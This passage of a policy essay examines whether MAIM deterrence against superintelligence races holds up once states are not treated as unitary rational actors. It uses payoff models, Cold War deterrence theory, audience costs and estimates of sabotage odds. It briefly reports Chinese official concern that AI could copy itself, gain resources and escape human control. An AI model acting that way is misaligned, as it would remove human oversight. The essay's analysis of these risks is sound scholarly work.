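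| More than 50 | The state races even if sabotage is certain |

The calculation assumes that a leader whose project is sabotaged escapes *B*, since voters can blame the foreign attacker. If *B* is above 50, the leader loses more by holding back than half of what a successful race is worth. The payoffs are those of whoever decides, and a president facing an election may care more about the next year than about the country's long-term position, so *B* can be this high even though it would be strange for the country as a whole. Such a leader can be perfectly rational, but it is wrong to assume that the leader's interests are the same as the state's.

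Audience costs can also strengthen the saboteur's threat. Mueller lists public commitments that would be politically damaging to abandon as one way to make limited threats believable. In the four-step example above, a Chinese or American attack had a 0.40 chance of happening and succeeding. If a public promise to attack raises the chance of authorisation from 0.7 to 0.95, the overall chance rises to about 0.55. But a public ultimatum also makes compliance look like surrender. If it raises the racing leader's *B* from 0 to 30, the chance needed to deter rises from 0.67 to 0.87, and the shortfall grows from about 0.27 to 0.32.

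With these numbers, a private warning would work better. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy similarly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey on condition that the Soviets kept the promise secret. The regular dialogue between rivals that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend could also be private.

Later research has cast doubt on the size of audience costs. Michael Tomz's survey experiments, published in 2007, did find that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. But in *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for the effect in crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of it. Leaders tended to avoid threats that would tie their hands, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether the leader's actions matched their words.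 Marc Trachtenberg reached a similarly sceptical conclusion from a historical study of great-power crises. In another experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president could reduce the audience cost by saying that new information had justified the change.

This makes broken promises alone less likely to produce a large *B*. *B* could still be large for other reasons, since Snyder and Borghard also argued that people care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat. An American president who let China lead in AI might lose public support over it even after keeping every promise.

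### Agreements that both countries can accept

The more stable forms of MAIM include inspections, which states would have to negotiate. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics: The Logic of Two-Level Games* (1988) describes such negotiations as two games played at once. Leaders bargain with each other, and each has to get the result accepted at home. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the agreements a leader could get accepted at home. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

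On an invented scale of inspections from 0 (none) to 10 (complete access to every data centre), the American and Chinese leaders might both be happy with 5. But if the Chinese security services will tolerate at most 4, and the US Senate won't trust anything below 6, there is no deal. Treating each state as a single actor would hide this problem, because the two leaders agree.

A small win-set can also be useful in bargaining, since a president can say truthfully that the Senate will reject anything weaker. If both sides do this, they may end up with no agreement.

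### Pressure in favour of restraint

Domestic politics can also discourage a race. In the early 1980s a mass movement in the United States demanded a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in 1982 voters backed a freeze in most of the states that put it on the ballot. If the public rewards a leader for holding back, *B* is negative. When *B* is −40, the chance of sabotage needed to deter the leader falls to 0.40, which even the unreliable chain of agencies in the four-step example roughly meets.

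A cautious public can weaken the threat of sabotage too. President Obama had warned Syria against using chemical weapons, but after a large gas attack in 2013 he asked Congress to approve strikes and found little support there or among voters. The strikes never happened, and Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons under a deal between the United States and Russia. Voters who dislike an AI race may dislike bombing another country's data centres at least as much. Public caution therefore helps MAIM most when it is strong in the racing state and weak in the state threatening sabotage, but the two publics may not differ in this way.

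Chinese leaders worry about staying in power even though they don't face competitive elections. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Communist Party's rule, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). That concern could make the Party more inclined to tighten control of AI at home, and also to sabotage foreign systems if it came to see them as the source of the danger.

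### What Beijing was saying

MAIM needs leaders on both sides to see superintelligence as dangerous. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the first official Chinese response was dismissive. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper sound global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The next day, Guo said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control" (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

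The second statement is consistent with a longer record of official Chinese concern. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces this concern to a September 2024 safety framework, which said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping stressed that AI must always be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The newest version of the framework, National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes closest to MAIM's main worry. Its preface describes a self-accelerating trend in which AI recursively improves itself, and calls for vigilance about whether the process could move beyond human prediction and control.

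*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that in November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Most of these statements concern AI escaping everyone's control. They contain much less about MAIM's other scenario, in which one country keeps control of superintelligence and dominates the rest. Chen came closer to this when he wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, but he was worried about cyberattacks, which are a much smaller threat than the loss of national independence. Industry opinion was also divided. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Huawei's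 rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks the Americans were debating, and suggested that its developers might need to speed up to experience them. Public statements are also a poor guide to what a government would do in secret, so Beijing may fear American superintelligence more than it admits.

### From analysts to leaders

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese security analysts grasp the stakes as well as American ones do, and China's official documents make this fairly believable. It is harder to tell whether the person who decides shares that understanding. In 1941 Soviet intelligence repeatedly warned Stalin that Germany was about to invade, but he dismissed the warnings.

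There is some evidence that advisers influence decisions. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and Min, 2024) studies how advisers' attitudes to force affect what a state does. According to a talk abstract by Kertzer (2022), the project covered 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and estimated how hawkish 1,073 decision-makers were. The researchers argue that these attitudes shape state behaviour even though the president is in charge. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja up to a point, but the study concerns the general attitudes to force of people who took part in those deliberations. An analyst who understands an intelligence recursion may be several levels below anyone who meets the president.

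Donald Trump's statements in 2026 show that a leader's position on AI can be unsettled. He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a report on his September summit with Xi. At the summit, the two governments nevertheless agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By 20 November, Trump was talking about "joint guardrails" with Xi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

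Perhaps advisers had persuaded Trump, or perhaps he found the new language useful in diplomacy. Either way, a Chinese planner who had based a deterrent threat on Trump's apparent beliefs in September would have had to reconsider it in November. None of the reported agreements commits either country to forgo superintelligence or includes a threat of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that most people don't yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as security experts grasp the implications, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments could then justify sabotage to their citizens more easily. The change might also lower *B*, because a public that saw the race as aggression would punish its leader less for stopping.

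The comparison with MAD supports the claim that norms can change, but suggests that they may change slowly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but the superpowers did not sign a treaty limiting missile defences, which left each open to the other's retaliation, until 1972. Kennedy and Khrushchev were quite cautious before then, so leaders can be careful without a settled doctrine, but both men had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Leaders deciding whether to fear an intelligence recursion may have no comparable evidence until one is under way, and by Hendrycks's estimate they would then have months to act.

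## Whether deterrence needs unitary, rational states

Nuclear deterrence also had to work through divided agencies, mistaken leaders and domestic politics, and the superpowers never fought a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja draw on this history in their September 2025 general reply to MAIM's critics. They argue that criticisms based on MAD's assumptions, which they say include rationality, are mostly "unhelpful" because MAD succeeded even though reality strained those assumptions. They add that MAIM works by pre-emption. A rival disrupts a project that looks like an imminent threat, so MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution (knowing who carried out an attack). They also think many complaints about MAIM are really about superintelligence races in general.

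### Testing the reply

Pre-emption removes one demand for rationality, because wrecking a data centre puts it out of use even if the leaders who wanted it can't weigh costs and benefits. But this is sabotage rather than deterrence, and it depends heavily on the saboteur, who has to act on a forecast. Slow or quarrelling agencies are therefore a bigger problem for MAIM than they were for MAD, since a government that does nothing under MAIM lets its rival race for AI dominance, whereas under MAD the peace continues if a hesitant government does nothing.

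The point about retaliation applies only to the saboteur, which has nothing to retaliate for. The racing state might retaliate, and a leader deciding whether to authorise an attack will consider that. On attribution, Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would do it. But they also want rivals to use escalating attacks to "communicate rising discomfort", and an anonymous attack communicates very little, especially if the victim doesn't realise that it was an attack.

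Bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any superintelligence race dangerous. But Hendrycks and Khoja also make claims about how states decide. Their argument here begins "If states are rational", and they later say that no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it anticipated the response they describe. The original paper also called for keeping destabilising AI capabilities in the hands of rational actors, so critics did not simply import the assumption of rationality from MAD. MAIM also adds a risk by discouraging states from heavily protecting their AI projects, which would make any mistaken attack by an agency more damaging.

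Hendrycks and Khoja have a fallback argument that assumes much less rationality. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. This seems right, but it only shows that deterrence would slow a race, which is a much smaller achievement than preventing one.

Perfect rationality wouldn't guarantee restraint either. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts both sides equally. In a simplified version, a rival is going ahead anyway, winning is worth *V*, and a disaster that neither side can avoid reduces each side's payoff by *D*. Racing is then worth *V* − *D* and waiting is worth −*D*, so the difference is *V*, however large *D* is. A loss that falls only on the racer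 doesn't cancel out, and Tan finds that a large enough private liability can stop players from deploying AI at an expected loss. Sabotage imposes a loss of this kind, which counts in MAIM's favour. But each of Tan's players is a single decision-maker, and in a real government the loss would have to fall on whoever decides in order to deter them.

### What one Cold War can prove

The claim that MAD succeeded rests on one history. Suppose the superpowers had run the same risk of nuclear war every year:

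| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 45 years without one | Chance of 100 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% |
| 1% | 64% | 37% |
| 2% | 40% | 13% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.6% |

Surviving the Cold War is strong evidence against a 5 per cent yearly risk of deterrence failing, but it hardly helps distinguish a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, complain that states behave as if nuclear deterrence will work forever, although it is almost certain to fail eventually. This objection is less damaging to MAIM than to MAD, because Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can build something more stable. If the yearly risk of failure is 2 per cent, deterrence has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

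It is also unclear how much deterrence contributed to the peace. Lebow and Stein's *Deterrence and the Cold War* describes a dispute between strategists who think the American arsenal restrained the Soviet Union and critics who regard nuclear weapons as a root cause of the conflict. If Soviet leaders never wanted to attack, their restraint doesn't show that MAD can work when its assumptions fail.

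Some departures from strict rationality may even have helped in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues mention an argument by Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, that an AI programmed on the rational actor assumption might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. That supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that deterrence can survive even if decision-makers don't calculate perfectly, but it doesn't show whether officials would have the same good sense about AI.

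### The dispute of 1989

Deterrence theorists debated rationality in a 1989 symposium in the journal *World Politics*. *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (Achen and Snidal, 1989) was the main defence of rational deterrence theory. In its version of the theory, a threat deters when the target, by its own estimates, expects to do worse by attacking than by leaving things as they are. The toy model has the same structure.

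Achen and Snidal disagreed about whether leaders actually do such calculations, but both thought it didn't matter as long as leaders behave as if they did. They compared deterrence theory to Newton's laws, which people could believe before physicists fully understood gravitation. They also argued that case studies of failed deterrence are a biased test of the theory, because researchers who study crises see the threats that were defied and miss those that prevented a crisis.

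Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, replied that the theory describes "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments". They listed four assumptions that the evidence contradicts: that would-be attackers pursue their goals rationally, will take risks for gains, face no domestic constraints, and can tell whether they are the challenger or the defender.

The last of these could cause particular trouble for MAIM. Rehman and his RAND colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. An American president who thinks the United States is protecting itself from China might sincerely see Chinese sabotage as unprovoked aggression, while Chinese leaders sincerely see it as defence. Each would then expect the other to back down.

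In *Rational Deterrence*, Jervis took a position in between. He argued that many of the case-study findings fit some version of rational theory, but many others don't, because leaders behave inconsistently and choose policies that serve them badly. Researchers also have to find out leaders' values and beliefs separately, because the theory can't supply them. In the toy model, they would need to learn how much a particular leader values winning and how likely that leader thinks sabotage is.

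Jervis also criticised a comparison between leaders and athletes, who can play as if they had solved the equations of motion. Athletes practise constantly and see at once whether they have missed. Leaders face far fewer and more complicated cases, and seldom get clear feedback. This objection seems decisive for superintelligence, since no leader has ever faced a rival's intelligence recursion.

He also remarks in a footnote that if deterrence theory has changed what governments do, it can't have explained what they did before. This applies well to MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to sabotage superintelligence projects of their own accord, but also expect experts to need time to understand why states should. These expectations could both be right, but only if the experts understand the reasons before the race is over.

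Achen and Snidal seem right that a collection of failures can't show how often deterrence fails. But they were defending a theory of how states generally behave, whereas MAIM depends on two or three particular governments behaving as predicted in a handful of decisions.

Fearon (2002) explained why researchers kept disagreeing about the record. A state that sees its rival cares deeply about an issue will start a crisis only if it is very determined itself. The most believable threats made during a crisis therefore tend to be aimed at the opponents who are hardest to stop, so they often fail even if everyone is rational. A government that began an intelligence recursion knowing it risked sabotage would probably be one of these determined opponents, so the later warnings on MAIM's escalation ladder would have to work on the governments least likely to heed them.

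### Choosing consistently and reasoning well

Part of the argument arises because "rational" has two meanings. The political scientist Frank Zagare distinguishes instrumental rationality, which means choosing what one prefers among the options as one sees them, from procedural rationality, which means having accurate beliefs and reasoning calmly about them. A leader who races because he or she wrongly thinks sabotage is unlikely is instrumentally but not procedurally rational. Zagare (2023) describes the players in his theory as "rational (or purposeful)" at all times, in the weaker, instrumental sense.

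Deterrence requires only instrumental rationality, which most individual leaders probably have. But a government can lack it even when every member has it, as in the example of the three ministers whose majority preferences form a cycle. A president or Party leader with final authority can break the cycle. MAIM therefore depends more on someone having final authority over AI than on that person being wise.

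Zagare's main complaint is that classical deterrence theory uses rationality inconsistently. He explains this in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* with the game of Chicken, in which two states each choose to cooperate or defect. Here 4 is a player's best result and 1 the worst:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 for A, 3 for B | 2 for A, 4 for B |
| **A defects** | 4 for A, 2 for B | 1 for A, 1 for B |

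If A defects, B gets 2 by yielding and 1 by fighting, so a rational B yields. A rational A knows this and defects. Classical deterrence theory can explain a lasting peace only by treating each state as rational when a threat deters it and irrational when it threatens mutual destruction. In *Reconciling rationality with deterrence*, Zagare calls the classical theory logically inconsistent and proposes one that applies rationality consistently.

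MAIM may avoid this problem, because a saboteur could prefer attacking to yielding. Suppose a leader rates the harm of domination by a rival at 100 and the harm of nuclear war at 1,000, and expects an attack to stop the project. Attacking is then better if the chance of it causing war is below 10 per cent. If the leader sees only a 30 per cent chance that the project would lead to domination, the limit falls to 3 per cent. A cyberattack might stay below that limit, but a missile strike on a nuclear power probably wouldn't.

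Deterrence theory doesn't have to assume rational choice. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* reworks three standard deterrence games using prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point and feel losses more strongly. Threats can still work in these games, but predicting whether they will requires knowing what each leader regards as the starting point. A president who takes American leadership in AI for granted would see a halt as a loss and might gamble to avoid it.

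### Leaving something to chance

Imperfect control can also make a threat stronger. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described how a state could threaten a nuclear war that it would never deliberately start. It could take steps that raise the risk of a war neither side wants, which he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". The enemy then has to worry about accidents and misunderstandings as well as the leader's intentions. The Cold War's near-accidents suggest that such worries were justified.

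The toy model shows how this could help MAIM. If the racer loses 50 from sabotage, it holds back once the chance of sabotage reaches 0.67. Suppose each act of sabotage also carries a 5 per cent chance of a war in which the racer would lose a further 2,000. Its expected loss from sabotage rises from 50 to 150, and the threshold falls to 100/250, or 0.40. That is about the chance of successful sabotage in the four-step example, so an unreliable government could just about deter the racer. But the war would also hurt the saboteur, so its leader may refuse to authorise the attack.

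Accidental sabotage weakens deterrence if it also hits states that are holding back. If a state that doesn't race still faces a 30 per cent chance of sabotage, restraint is worth less to it, and the probability of sabotage needed to deter racing rises from 0.67 to 0.77. If sabotage is equally likely whatever the state does, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) more than holding back, so the state races unless sabotage is certain. A cyber unit that sabotages projects at random therefore gives its rivals no reason to stop, because the risk deters them only if racing increases it. Accidents might still help deter racing if agencies became more aggressive after detecting an intelligence recursion.

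### Making restraint believable

A threat must also come with a believable promise not to attack a state that complies. Dividing power within a government may make that promise more believable, because a leader who needs other people's consent can't easily break it alone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this idea to a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival even if it developed the technology first. Among other measures, they suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, which would make ignoring Congress more politically damaging for a president.

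They acknowledge that, in their model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance, and superintelligence could make dominance very valuable. Leaders change, and American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. The law also has gaps. A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that last more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no service members and end sooner. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can report covert action to only eight members of Congress.

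The exception for covert action matters a lot for MAIM because the lower rungs of its escalation ladder are mostly covert operations. Congressional checks could make it easier to believe a US promise not to bomb Chinese data centres, but they would do less for a promise not to hack them. The same checks would also weaken the US threat to strike, because a Chinese leader might doubt that Congress would approve an attack even on a project that really was racing.

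If an American promise of restraint reassured China, China would have less reason to sabotage American projects, so restraint is partly an alternative to MAIM. Patell and Guest criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states can't trust a rival with superintelligence without considering whether the rival could earn that trust.

### Attacks on rivals' weapons programmes

To show how pre-emption differs from nuclear retaliation, Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The Trump administration said it didn't need approval from Congress, but some of its members disagreed. A divided government can evidently carry out a preventive attack when the president wants one.

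The Iranian case is much weaker as an example of deterrence. Iran had faced sabotage, the killing of its scientists and threats of bombing for over a decade, yet it kept enriching uranium. The 2025 strikes did not settle the conflict either, since the United States was at war with Iran by the spring of 2026.

States have sometimes attacked other countries' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In a 2010 statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases since 1941 in which states attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered doing so. They argued that states turn to force when a particular country's programme seems especially threatening, for example after a violent conflict with that country. This fits MAIM's claim that fear drives sabotage. But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the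 United States and China both have them.

Cases with a nuclear-armed target look different. In 1969, during a border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. China had a small nuclear arsenal by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack the facilities. Covert action may be easier than an open attack. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many test launches failed, though it is hard to say how many of those failures sabotage caused. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile later that year.

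Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The works they cite on this point include Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

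Covert sabotage of a nuclear power's AI projects therefore seems quite plausible, and open bombing much less so. This is a difficulty for MAIM because covert sabotage usually harms the racing state less, so it must be closer to certain to deter.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney openly treats the United States and China as unified actors, so his review is useful for testing that assumption. He distinguishes MAIM as a prediction from MAIM as a recommendation. The prediction is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is based on the view that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly under the continuing threat of sabotage. His estimate of about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) applies to the prediction.

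The objection most directly affects the two probabilities set at 0.6, that of effective Chinese attacks and that of the United States backing down. If disagreement among agencies lowers the first to 0.4 and domestic politics lowers the second to 0.4, the result is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 11 per cent. The lower figures are illustrative, but fairly modest doubts about each government more than halve the estimate.

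Delaney calls his premises "largely independent". Multiplying his figures doesn't require independence, since each is conditional on the ones before it, but independence matters when one figure changes. He notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If American politics reduces the chance that the United States backs down from 0.6 to 0.4, the estimate falls to about 17 per cent if China doesn't notice, or to 14 per cent if it does and its chance of attacking drops to 0.5. But China would probably attack mainly when it expected the United States to back down, so the chance of backing down after an attack could be higher than American politics in general would suggest.

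The 0.7 probability that China would expect to be disempowered may also depend on the assumption that states are unitary and rational. One commenter on the review pictured China's leaders as ageing party officials whose technology executives would always assure them that China was close behind. Such leaders might never expect American superintelligence to end their rule. But foreign analysts may see more unity in the United States than there is. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. That perception could make China more willing to attack, though the United States would be no more willing to back down.

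In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues offer new evidence against the unitary actor assumption, though they don't discuss it directly. They argue that the story of a race with China comes mostly from American sources, including a technology industry that lobbies for it. They compare this with past cases in which groups with inside information and narrow interests exaggerated foreign threats. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a government bent on winning a race would be unlikely to do. A lobby can persuade a president to value winning more while other parts of the same government help the rival.

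The objection applies less to MAIM as a recommendation, since advice can be good even if governments are unlikely to follow it unprompted. For readers who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests preparing war plans for different MAIM scenarios, so that leaders who suddenly decide to halt a rival's project have better options. This advice makes most sense if governments are not unitary rational actors, because a state that could devise and carry out the best response on the day would have little need of plans.
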